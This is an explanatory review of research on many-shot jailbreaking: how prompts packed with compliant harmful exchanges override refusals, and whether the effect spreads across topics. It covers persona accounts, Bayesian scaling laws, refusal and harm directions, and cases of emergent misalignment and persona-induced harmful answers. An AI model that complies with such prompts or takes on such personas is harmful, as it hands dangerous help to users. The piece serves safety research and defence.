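# Whether harmful examples in a prompt make a language model comply with unrelated harmful requests

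## How examples in a prompt can override a refusal, and three explanations

A large language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should follow its prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies. Chat assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are language models trained to help with most requests and refuse harmful ones. One way to defeat that training is to put a series of exchanges before a harmful request, in which an assistant answers other harmful requests. With enough of these exchanges, a model may answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have documented the effect in many models since 2024, but it is much less clear what the examples change in the model.

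### Learning from examples

Examples in a prompt can change a model's behavior without changing its weights, the numbers set by training, and this is called in-context learning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning without training* that models learn patterns this way even when the patterns never appeared in training, and that the mechanisms remain largely unknown.

A harmless labeling task shows the effect. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked a model to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but swapped the labels in the prompt's examples, so a cheerful sentence might be labeled "negative". Without examples, the model uses the labels in their ordinary sense. As swapped examples are added to the prompt, its answers shift to the new scheme. This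 happens without retraining, and the model returns to the ordinary labels when a new prompt has no examples.

Each worked example in a prompt is called a shot, or demonstration. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes the usual n-shot prompt as n pairs of input and output, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), followed by another input, xₙ₊₁, whose output the model has to supply. In the prompts discussed here, x is a request and y is an assistant's answer. A few-shot prompt has a handful of these pairs, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to hundreds.

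Swapped labels resemble refusals in that the model starts with a strong default and the examples push against it. The prior is the probability a model assigns to a behaviour before it has seen any examples, and developers try to make the prior for a harmful answer very low.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and kinds of harm

They do this after the main training run, which teaches the model to predict huge amounts of text, including plenty that no developer would want an assistant to write. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on sample conversations, and preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, went through both steps and then a round of reinforcement learning. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) examines the model at each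 stage.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several families of jailbreaks, including persuasive rewrites of the request, conversations that lead up to it over many turns, and disguised requests. A prompt full of examples can state the final request plainly, because any change in the model's answer comes from the examples before it. This makes the method convenient for research, since an experimenter can hold the request fixed and vary only the examples.

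Experiments can vary the kind of harm. *AILuminate*, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, uses twelve categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, breaches of privacy and specialised advice. It lists sexual content and sex-related crimes separately.

Other benchmarks define the categories differently, and some neighbouring categories overlap. Shots are topic-mismatched when they come from one category and the final request comes from another.

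Studies also measure compliance differently. Dai and Patel use an automated classifier to identify refusals and count every other reply as compliance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, use a safety classifier to judge whether an attack succeeded. A rambling reply that neither refuses nor gives anything dangerous would count as compliance under the first method but might not count as a successful attack under the second.

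### The many-shot result of 2024

Prompts with hundreds of examples, or shots, became practical only when models could accept long inputs. At the start of 2023 the limit was around 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about the length of a long essay. A year later some models accepted a million. In *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues (2024) filled long prompts with demonstrations of undesirable behaviour and found that the attack worked on the most widely used closed models of the day. Its effectiveness followed a power law in the number of shots, up to hundreds of shots.

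*Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), from Anthropic, where much of this work took place, tested prompts with up to 256 examples. A handful of examples generally did not override the refusal. Past a certain number, the share of harmful answers from Claude 2.0, then a current model, rose in all four groups of requests plotted: violent or hateful statements, deception, discrimination, and regulated content such as drugs and gambling.

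The power law describes the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. A lower value means a likelier answer. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, write the law, for n examples, as

L(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

where C sets the starting height, α the speed of the fall and K the floor. Take C = 10, α = ½ and K = 0, numbers chosen only for illustration. Each fourfold increase in the number of shots then halves L. The probability of the harmful answer is e^(−L), which comes to about 0.005% with one shot, 0.7% with four, 8% with sixteen, 29% with 64 and 54% with 256. So a perfectly smooth law can look like a threshold to anyone who counts only the answers that come out: almost nothing happens for the first few examples, and then a good deal does.

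Bigelow and colleagues later replicated the many-shot curve on yes-or-no questions about whether the model shares the attitudes of, for example, a psychopathic character. Within 128 examples, the probability of the matching answer rose slowly, then quickly as it passed roughly one half, then levelled off. A power law in the number of examples fitted the rise. Agreeing with a nasty statement is less serious than giving dangerous instructions, so the replication supports the shape of the curve more than the size of the danger. Arora and colleagues fitted the power law to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that a formula derived from Bayes' theorem fitted about equally well.

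Anthropic reported two further findings that suggest in-context learning is the source of the effect. Performance on harmless tasks improved with more examples along the same kind of power law, and larger models, which tend to be better at learning from examples, often complied after fewer of them. The inference seems sound, but it leaves open the main question of what the model learns from the examples. It could pick up a topic, a layout, a rule, or the character of a speaker, and a power law is compatible with all of these.

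### Why the topic of the examples matters

If the examples in the prompt and the final request are all about fraud, almost any explanation could account for the model complying. It may have become more likely to comply in general, it may have stopped recognizing fraud as harmful, or it may have continued a series of answers about fraud.

If the fraud examples are followed by a request about weapons, they give the model almost no information about whether weapons are dangerous. If the model complies anyway, an explanation that relies on the examples making the request seem harmless becomes much less plausible. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* reports that the attack is robust to changes of subject.

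Neither result of the test is conclusive. Examples about fraud might lower the model's standard of harm for all topics, including weapons, in which case compliance would spread even though harm recognition had changed. If compliance doesn't spread, the model might have learned a narrow rule about fraud, or its prior probability of answering weapons requests might be too low for the same number of examples to overcome. A fair comparison therefore needs a third condition, in which examples about weapons precede the weapons request.

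### Three accounts

On the general compliance account, the more examples a prompt contains, the more likely the model is to comply with the next request, whatever its subject, because each example shows an assistant complying. The model may still detect harm in the final request just as strongly as before, but this no longer leads to a refusal. In the strongest version of the account, even harmless exchanges should increase compliance, since they also show an assistant complying. A more moderate version gives harmful examples extra weight. As Dai and Patel point out, a model already answers harmless requests by default, so another harmless exchange may add no information.

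On the harm reassessment account, the change comes earlier, in what the model classifies as harmful. After dozens of similar requests that an assistant has treated as routine, the model no longer classifies a request as harmful when it normally would, so nothing triggers a refusal. Its willingness to answer requests that it does classify as harmful may not have changed. This account has a narrow form, in which only the demonstrated kind of harm comes to look acceptable, and a broad form, in which the whole boundary between harmful and acceptable requests moves. The narrow form makes much more specific predictions, and topic-mismatched shots test it directly.

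The pattern continuation account starts from the fact that language models extend text. If a prompt presents a run of harmful answers as the assistant's own and then leaves a space for the next answer, the most likely continuation is another harmful answer. Under this account, the effect depends on the role the prompt gives to the examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, distinguish a worked example, which proposes a way of responding, from a retrieved document, which only supplies claims. The same harmful words should therefore have a large effect as demonstrations and a small one as quoted evidence. The model may also pick up more than compliance. If the demonstrated answers are reckless, recklessness is part of the pattern and may carry over to questions that nobody would refuse. Harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to the topic of the examples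 are called broad misalignment.

The first two accounts also make claims about the inside of the model, which researchers can check when they have access to its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. The standard method averages the activations over a set of harmful prompts, does the same for harmless ones, and subtracts:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless), scaled to length one.

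The result is a direction, and a new prompt's position along it indicates how strongly the model represents the property. Chua and colleagues, following earlier work, compute two such directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They take the harm direction at the last token of the user's request and the refusal direction at a token between the request and the answer. The two directions diverge most in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, so one signal can fall while the other stays high. Chua and colleagues found that a jailbreak that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal, while one that reworded the request suppressed the harm signal. Neither jailbreak used examples of compliance, so these results show that a jailbreak can work in either way, but not which way examples work.

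The table sets out what follows from each account, with the narrow form of harm reassessment except where it says otherwise.

| Test | General compliance | Harm reassessment | Pattern continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-mismatched shots | Compliance rises about as much as with matched shots | Little or no rise; the broad form allows one | Compliance rises if the request fits the run of exchanges, less so as it departs from them |
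| Shots on varied topics | Stronger effect on a new topic, since variety points to a general rule | Effect on the topics shown, little on others | Stronger effect on a new topic, since answering is all that the examples share |
| Same text in a changed format | Layout matters little as long as an assistant visibly complies | Effect survives even when the text appears as quoted evidence | Effect mostly disappears once the text is no longer behaviour to continue |
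| Few examples | Small effect, larger where the prior is higher | Small effect, unless the examples make the harm look routine | Possibly large, if the cue to continue is strong |
| Unrelated harmless questions | Ordinary helpful answers, as there is nothing to refuse | Mostly ordinary answers; the broad form allows some careless advice | Harmful answers can appear (broad misalignment) |
| Internal signals | Harm signal stays up, refusal signal falls | Harm signal falls first, and the refusal signal with it | No firm prediction for either signal |

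Some rows distinguish the explanations better than others. General compliance and pattern continuation predict nearly the same results for varied topics, so distinguishing them requires changing the format or asking a harmless question. The internal signals are most useful for distinguishing general compliance from harm reassessment.

More than one of these accounts can be true. Continuing a pattern of compliance might work by weakening the refusal signal, in which case the first and third accounts describe one process at two levels. The same prompt might also make a model both detect less harm and become more ready to comply. In two small open models, Chen and colleagues found that the internal representation of a fixed harmful request moved steadily from the harmful region towards the harmless one as the number of examples rose from one to sixteen. They did not measure harm and refusal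 separately, so the result fits either of the first two accounts.

The right explanation may also differ between models. Liu and colleagues found that a few bad examples produced broad misalignment in versions of Gemini and Grok, but not in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. When Dai and Patel added harmless exchanges to a fixed number of harmful ones, compliance with harmful requests fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, did not change significantly in OLMo-3.1-32B and rose very slightly in GPT-OSS-20B. Harmful examples had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B to begin with, even with 128 shots in the prompt.

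## The case that examples raise a general readiness to comply

The general compliance account is most convincing as a claim about character. A prompt full of harmful answers gives a model evidence about the assistant that supposedly wrote them, and the model answers as that assistant would. An assistant that has just explained how to run a fraud and how to stalk someone probably doesn't refuse much, so its most likely response to another harmful request, on any subject, is to comply.

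Predicting text well often depends on this. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) start from pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to continue stories, speeches and forum arguments. To continue these texts well, it needs some representation of what the people in them know, want and tend to say. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas. On their view, post-training, the later phase that makes the model into a chat assistant, refines one persona, the Assistant, while the others remain available.

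Before developers used post-training to turn language models into assistants, they could do so with a prompt. Marks and colleagues cite 2021 work in which Askell and colleagues placed fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which was enough to make a model that only predicted text act as a rudimentary assistant. A many-shot jailbreak would be the same technique, but with examples of an assistant that complies with harmful requests.

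### From Bayes' theorem to a learning curve

Arora and colleagues turned this kind of inference into a formula. They suppose that any of several tasks, T₁ to T_M, might be producing the text in the prompt. For jailbreaks, each task can stand for a kind of assistant. Two numbers describe assistant m. Its prior, ρ_m, is its probability before any examples, and the priors of all the assistants add up to 1. Its per-example probability, p_m, is the probability that it would produce an example like those in the prompt. Once the model has read a prompt D, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of each assistant:

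P(T_m | D) = P(D | T_m)·ρ_m ÷ Σⱼ P(D | T_j)·ρ_j

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Arora and colleagues then assume that the n examples are independent and interchangeable, so that P(D | T_m) is p_m multiplied by itself n times. The probability of one more such example is the average of the p's, with each assistant weighted by its new probability:

P(next | D) = Σ p_m^(n+1)·ρ_m ÷ Σ p_m^n·ρ_m

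Each example multiplies an assistant's weight by p_m, the probability that the assistant would have written such an example. The weights of assistants that would rarely have done so shrink geometrically, and the assistant that best fits the examples ends up with nearly all the weight, even if it started with very little.

To fit real curves, Arora and colleagues reduce the sum to two terms and add a coefficient:

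P(n) = [(P⁺)^(Kn+1)·ρ⁺ + (P⁻)^(Kn+1)·ρ⁻] ÷ [(P⁺)^(Kn)·ρ⁺ + (P⁻)^(Kn)·ρ⁻]

Here ρ⁺ and P⁺ belong to the assistant that the examples portray, and ρ⁻ and P⁻ to all the alternatives combined. K is the efficiency coefficient, not the floor K in the power law above. Examples differ in length and in how much they reveal, so K sets how much of a full Bayesian update each one provides. At K = 0.1, ten examples together provide one full update.

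If ρ⁺ = 0.001, P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.01 and K = 0.1, again only for illustration, the probability of a harmful answer starts at 1.1% and rises to 3.5% after eight examples, 43% after sixteen and 80% after 32, then stays there. With these numbers, cutting ρ⁺ to a tenth of its value delays the rise by five or six examples but leaves the ceiling at 80%. If safety training mainly lowers the prior, as Arora and colleagues conclude from comparing a model before and after instruction tuning, a long enough prompt will undo its effect.

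So far the formula has no term for topic. Suppose there are three kinds of assistant: a refuser, a fraud specialist that helps with fraud but no other harmful request, and an all-round helper that answers anything. Examples about fraud make the refuser much less probable. But both the fraud specialist and the all-round helper would have written them, so the ratio between those two stays at its prior value however long the prompt grows. If all-round helpers start out nine times as probable as fraud specialists, compliance with a weapons request levels off at 90% of the level for fraud requests, and if the specialists are nine times as probable, at 10%. A few examples about a second kind of harm would favor the all-round helper over the fraud specialist.

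Bayes' theorem predicts that compliance spreads from one harm to another only if the prior favors all-round helpers over specialists, and whether it does depends on the text that models learn from. The best evidence for such a prior comes from training experiments. Marks and colleagues discuss emergent misalignment, in which researchers train a model to write insecure code and the model then expresses a wish to harm people or take over the world. The only connection between the two behaviors is the sort of person who would show both. When researchers reword the training prompts so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code, the broad effect disappears. The code is the same, but writing it on request suggests someone following instructions rather than a malicious saboteur. These experiments change a model's weights, so they show only that models link narrow bad behavior to a broad type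 of character, and not whether a prompt exploits the same link.

The Bayesian version also fits Dai and Patel's finding that harmless exchanges did little or nothing to raise compliance. The refuser and the all-round helper would both answer a question about soup, so that exchange isn't evidence for either one. The fall in compliance they found in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B needs a further explanation, perhaps that a run of everyday questions is slightly more typical of an ordinary assistant.

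### How well the law fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the Bayesian law on small GPT-2-style models trained on artificial text. The text came from five hidden sources in equal shares, so the law's priors should have been equal. When they fitted the law to the models' learning curves, the priors were noisy but roughly equal. Next they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest. They measured error as the typical gap between predicted and observed probabilities, divided by the average observed probability. The Bayesian law had the smallest error of the four formulas they tried, 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. When they fitted the first 10% instead, the power law did slightly better on average.

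The seven real models came from the Gemma and Llama families. Arora and colleagues gave each one fifty long prompts from each of six datasets: two of reasoning questions, three of personality questions and one of harmful requests. The average error overall was 0.160 for a logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for a power law bounded at both ends and 0.168 for the plain power law. The difference between the logistic curve and the Bayesian law was statistically significant, but the differences between the Bayesian law and the two power laws were not.

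These averages hide a large difference between kinds of question.

| Model | Bayesian law, personality questions | Bayesian law, harmful requests | Power law, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.08–0.10 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 0.10–0.11 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.08–0.10 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.04–0.06 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01–0.03 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
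| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01–0.02 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.01–0.02 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

An error of 1.21 means that predictions were typically off by more than the average probability. The error is large partly because it is divided by that average, and harmful answers are often improbable. The power law did about as badly in most models, so the poor fit isn't unique to the Bayesian law. Still, the Bayesian law fits worst on the only dataset about jailbreaks.

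That dataset has another weakness. To avoid running an expensive classifier on full answers, Arora and colleagues made every example answer open with the same short phrase and measured the probability of that phrase after the final request. A model could score highly by learning that answers in this prompt start with that phrase, without inferring anything about the assistant's character, so the pattern continuation account would predict the same curve.

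By the fitted values, Llama 3.1 8B learned slowly from harmful examples. K was 0.035, so it took about 29 examples to equal one full update, compared with fewer than five for true-or-false questions of general knowledge. P⁺ was 0.39, while on the personality questions it was close to 1. Read literally, this means that a model certain it was speaking as the compliant assistant would still use the opening phrase only 39% of the time. But the fits are so loose that these parameters deserve little weight.

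Formulas not based on Bayesian reasoning fit equally well, so Arora and colleagues call their results compatible with a Bayesian reading and don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

### Adding evidence in log odds

A learning curve alone can't show which formula describes the model's behavior, because too many formulas produce curves of a similar shape. Bigelow and colleagues added a second way to change the model's behavior and tested whether its effect combines with that of the examples as Bayes' theorem predicts.

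Their model uses log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and after taking logarithms, separate pieces of evidence simply add up. In the two-term law above, the log odds of the compliant assistant are ln(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + K·n·ln(P⁺/P⁻), a starting value plus a fixed amount per example. Bigelow and colleagues write

log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

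where N is the number of examples and b the starting log odds, strongly negative for behavior that a model almost never shows. γ sets how much evidence the examples carry. The exponent makes later examples count for less: at α = 0 each example would add the same amount, and as α approaches 1 extra examples add almost nothing. The remaining term, a·m, covers steering, in which an experimenter adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs. The direction is a difference of averages, like the harm direction described earlier, here between answers that match a persona and answers that don't. m is the strength of the push and a its effect per unit.

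Bayes' theorem gives no reason to discount independent examples. Bigelow and colleagues based the discount on power laws that earlier researchers had observed. The discount is plausible, since the fiftieth example from the same source mostly repeats what the first forty-nine have shown, but it means the equation is partly a description of known curves and not purely a theory.

The S-shape comes from turning log odds back into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)). Log odds of −4 mean a probability of 1.8%, −2 means 12%, 0 means 50%, 2 means 88% and 4 means 98%. Equal steps of evidence therefore do little at first, a great deal around the middle, and little again near the top. The crossover point N* is the number of examples at which the log odds reach zero and the persona becomes more likely than not:

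N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The outer exponent is greater than 1 for any α between 0 and 1, so N* changes more than proportionally with the starting log odds. A model that looks safe with a given number of examples may be well past the crossover with not many more.

For the tests, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 questions. Each question asks whether the model would make a given statement. Three sets portray psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two portray moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In each set, "yes" matches the persona half the time and "no" the other half, so a model that only copied the previous answers would be right about half the time. To do better, it has to work out which answer suits the character.

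The experiments used 0 to 128 examples and 33 steering strengths, with 100 random prompts for each combination. In Llama-3.1-8B, the equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities across the five sets. Predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results, although the crossover correlation in Qwen was lower, at 0.91. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98 and began to match the persona after only a few examples.

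These high correlations are less impressive than they look. Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that a model would match almost perfectly within 128 examples, so every data set contains the full S-curve. They tested the equation on held-out steering strengths rather than held-out example counts, so the 0.98 doesn't show that a curve fitted to results with eight examples would predict behavior at 128. The equation also fits averages over many prompts better than single prompts.

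The way steering and examples combine is better evidence. Steering the model toward the persona shifted the whole learning curve to the left, as if the model had already read some examples, and the two effects added up in log odds, as the equation requires. This suggests that examples change some quantity inside the model that an experimenter can also change directly. An exploratory check fits this interpretation less well. When Bigelow and colleagues computed the steering direction from prompts that already contained an example, it was quite different from the direction computed without any, and it steered the model more weakly at the same strength. They have no explanation for this. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

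### From personality quizzes to harmful requests

The main objection to using these persona experiments here is that none of them involves a harmful request. The model only answers "yes" or "no", and refusal isn't an option. Developers train models extensively to refuse help with weapons or malware, so a model may start out far less likely to give such help than to agree with a cynical remark. Refusal may also work through a different mechanism, for example one that stops the answer at a later stage regardless of the persona the model has adopted.

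The equation also represents only one concept and its opposite, such as psychopathic or not, or compliant or not, and this limit matters more for the question of topics. It means the equation can't distinguish an assistant that helps only with fraud from one that helps with any request, which is the distinction that topic-mismatched shots test. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The final question also always came from the same set as the examples, so all of these results are for matched shots.

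The curves Anthropic published in 2024 show compliance rising with the number of examples for several kinds of harmful request, so something like the S-curve also appears outside quizzes. But the rival accounts predict this rise too. The quiz results make it credible that a series of examples can change which character a model speaks as. The general account holds only if that change also determines how the model responds to harmful requests, including those on subjects the examples don't cover.

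### Personas in a model's activations

Several teams have looked for the characters directly. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) studied traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, an automated procedure wrote prompts to bring it out and prompts to bring out its opposite. The difference between the model's average activations in the two cases is called a persona vector. When researchers added the "evil" vector to a model's activations, the model began to talk about unethical acts, so the vector affects the model's behavior and isn't merely correlated with the trait. The vector was also active before the answer began, which is consistent with the model settling on a character first and then writing that character's lines.

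Anthropic tested this on two small open models and varied the persona mainly through instructions. According to Marks and colleagues, examples of a trait in the prompt also strengthen or weaken these vectors. The general account depends on this effect, but the finding concerns traits such as malice, and a model could become more willing to comply without becoming more malicious.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tracked how a model's internal persona changed as the prompt gained more examples. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of statements by one of three personas, then cued it to make another statement about itself. They expressed the model's activations at the cue as a mixture of three reference vectors, one per persona, with weights that add up to 1. With no statements in the prompt, each persona had a weight of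 about one third. By 128 statements, the weight on the correct persona had reached 0.95 and the other two had fallen almost to zero. Bayesian probabilities would behave this way if the model started with no preference among the three.

The comparison is only qualitative, because nobody knows the true Bayesian probabilities for such a prompt. Yan and colleagues could calculate them for tiny models trained on simple artificial data, such as rolls of loaded dice. In those models, the weights closely tracked the correct probabilities, and when the researchers overwrote the weights, the predictions moved toward the mixture that the new weights specified. They haven't overwritten the weights in a full-sized language model, so their evidence there is still observational.

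The same study found that small models can learn from a prompt either by recognizing a task from training or by working out a new one from the statistics of the prompt. The two ways use nearly perpendicular sets of directions. The character version of the general account depends on recognition, because the compliant assistant must be a character the model already represents. If harmful examples instead teach the model a new rule, we have less reason to expect compliance to spread as it would for a familiar type of person. Yan and colleagues didn't test harmful examples, so it is unknown which of the two occurs in a jailbreak.

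### Distance from the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide the closest link between character and harmful answers. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. These averages varied most along a line from fantastical characters to sober professional ones, and the default assistant was almost at the professional end. The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average activation minus the average over all the roles. A model's position along this axis roughly measures how far it has moved from its default character.

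The axis appears to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues used it to steer two models that had only been pre-trained, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Post-training seems to build the Assistant largely out of such characters, as Marks and colleagues' view would predict. Lu and colleagues write that it "only loosely tethers" the model to the Assistant.

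Researchers tested whether distance from the Assistant matters for safety by giving models a persona likely to help with harm, then asking a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time with the persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the question alone. Steering toward the Assistant lowered the rate considerably. The steered models usually answered in a harmless way rather than refusing, so the axis doesn't simply control whether a model refuses or complies. For example, when asked for ways to disrupt a business, a steered model suggested organizing a boycott.

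A second experiment comes closer to testing topic-mismatched shots. The first turn of each conversation assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked a question unrelated to harm. The second turn made one of 440 harmful requests. The further the model's first answer was from the Assistant, the more often it complied in the second turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The change of character in the harmless first turn carried over to many kinds of harmful requests, and the general account says examples have the same effect. But correlations of this size mean that distance accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. Much of the rest depends on which character the model moved toward. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model complied more as a demon.

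Lu and colleagues also intervened in the opposite direction. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations h at a layer only when they fall below a threshold τ along the axis v:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis. When it is above the threshold τ, the minimum is zero and the activations don't change. When it is below, the formula raises it to τ. Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Movement away from the Assistant therefore causes much of the harm in this kind of jailbreak. The remaining 40% or so may come from characters that do harm while staying within the Assistant's usual range, or from something other than character.

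In all these tests, an instruction specified the character the model should play. A many-shot prompt has no such instruction, so the model has to infer the character from the behavior in the examples, and that inference may not last. Lu and colleagues found that in long conversations, the content of the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well, but predicted the change from the previous turn much less well. They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message. If the same holds in a many-shot prompt, the final request could pull the model back toward the Assistant, however many examples came before it. But their conversations were about coding, writing, therapy and philosophy, with no run of consistent demonstrations, so evidence for a character may build up more steadily in a jailbreak. Measuring the model's position on the axis as the number of harmful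 examples grows would show whether it does.

### Whether refusal belongs to the character

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their persona account is, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network only runs the Assistant, as an operating system runs a program, so understanding the character is enough to understand the behavior. At the other, the network has goals of its own and the Assistant is a mask. In between, some simple mechanism might select among personas in ways that no persona's own motives explain. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training could make the persona account less accurate.

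For many-shot jailbreaks, the more pressing question is whether refusal is one of the Assistant's traits or a separate mechanism added in post-training. Some of Marks and colleagues' own evidence points to a separate mechanism. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document that purported to explain how to make a biological weapon, with no user or assistant in it. The model changed the subject every time. If refusal belonged only to the Assistant, the model should have continued this text like any other document. Researchers who compared models before and after post-training also found a few internal features that exist only afterward, under 1% of the total in one study, and these often relate to behaviors that include refusal. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, which would be consistent with the persona explanation.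 They also allow for something like a content filter on top of the simulation.

Marks and colleagues also discuss attacks in which researchers use an optimization procedure to find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests. These are hard to explain as a change of persona, because no sensible inference about character leads from gibberish to a compliant assistant. Marks and colleagues attribute the attacks to faults in how the network renders the Assistant, which may be right. If so, a model can comply without a change of persona, and compliance after a many-shot prompt isn't by itself evidence that the persona has changed.

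A separate refusal mechanism could help the general account by explaining why a model that has taken on a thoroughly compliant persona still refuses the most dangerous requests. But if every failure of compliance to spread across topics can be attributed to that mechanism, the account becomes hard to refute. Measuring the persona independently of the answer, with Yan and colleagues' weights or the position on the Assistant Axis, would make the account easier to test. If a model complied with an unrelated harmful request while its persona had not moved, that would count against this version of the account. If its persona had moved a long way and it still refused, that would point to a separate refusal mechanism.

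## The case that examples change what the model registers as harmful

Whether a request is harmful depends partly on the setting. A question about the fatal dose of a common medicine is routine at a poison control center but alarming from an anonymous stranger. According to the harm reassessment account, examples in a prompt also provide context of this kind. When an assistant answers one harmful request after another and nobody objects, the exchanges are evidence that such requests are acceptable in that setting.

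On this view, a jailbreak resembles the task with swapped labels, in which a model learned from examples to call cheerful financial news "negative". Each answer in the prompt in effect labels the request before it "acceptable". Unlike the general compliance account, this view doesn't require the model to become a more reckless character.

Harmless exchanges give the model no evidence about where the line between acceptable and harmful requests is, which would explain why Dai and Patel found that they can't replace harmful ones. Their experiments on order fit the account less well. With 32 harmless and 32 harmful exchanges in the prompt, moving the harmful ones from the start to the end raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, 19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 in OLMo-3.1-32B. Either order gives the model the same evidence about what the setting allows. The model might weigh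 recent evidence more heavily, but the account doesn't predict that.

Another result is harder to reconcile with this view. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers put 100 exchanges of harmful medical advice before each question to Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, as though the model had given the advice itself. If examples make the kind of harm they demonstrate look acceptable, the model should have given some bad medical advice. It gave none in the 194 medical questions it answered. It left another 46 unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of tokens, which never happened after examples of correct advice. If it had come to see bad advice as routine, it should have had less to deliberate about. Still, this is one model, and giving bad advice isn't the same as answering a harmful request. A model's activations are better evidence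 of what it registers as harmful, because its behavior can't show that directly.

### One direction for refusal

Researchers can find a harm direction by the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If harmful prompts average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length one. To place a new prompt along this direction, researchers multiply its activation by the direction, number by number, and add the results. A prompt at (4, 7) scores 4, close to the harmful average of 5. The second number doesn't affect the score, because the two groups have the same average there. Real activations have thousands of numbers and change with the layer and the token, so researchers also have to choose where to measure.

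The method picks up any difference between the two groups. If the harmful prompts mention chemistry more often, the direction will partly track chemistry, so careful researchers match the prompts by topic. Even then, the groups differ in whether the model is about to refuse, because a chat model refuses nearly all plainly harmful prompts and answers nearly all harmless ones.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. From 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, they computed a candidate direction for every layer and for every formatting token between the instruction and the answer. They kept the candidate that worked best at preventing refusals when removed and causing them when added. Removing this direction largely stopped refusals in models that had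 refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The yoga answer may show that the model registered yoga as harmful, or it may be a stock refusal, since stock refusals tend to mention danger. For a time, researchers often treated the refusal direction as a measure of harm, which assumes the first reading.

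### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that they refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer sat among other harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, they grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

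Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether a given request, such as help with making a cake, could cause harm, and required them to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". For a dangerous request, steering against the harm direction changed "Certainly" to "No". Models can therefore at least undergo the change that examples would have to produce on the reassessment account.

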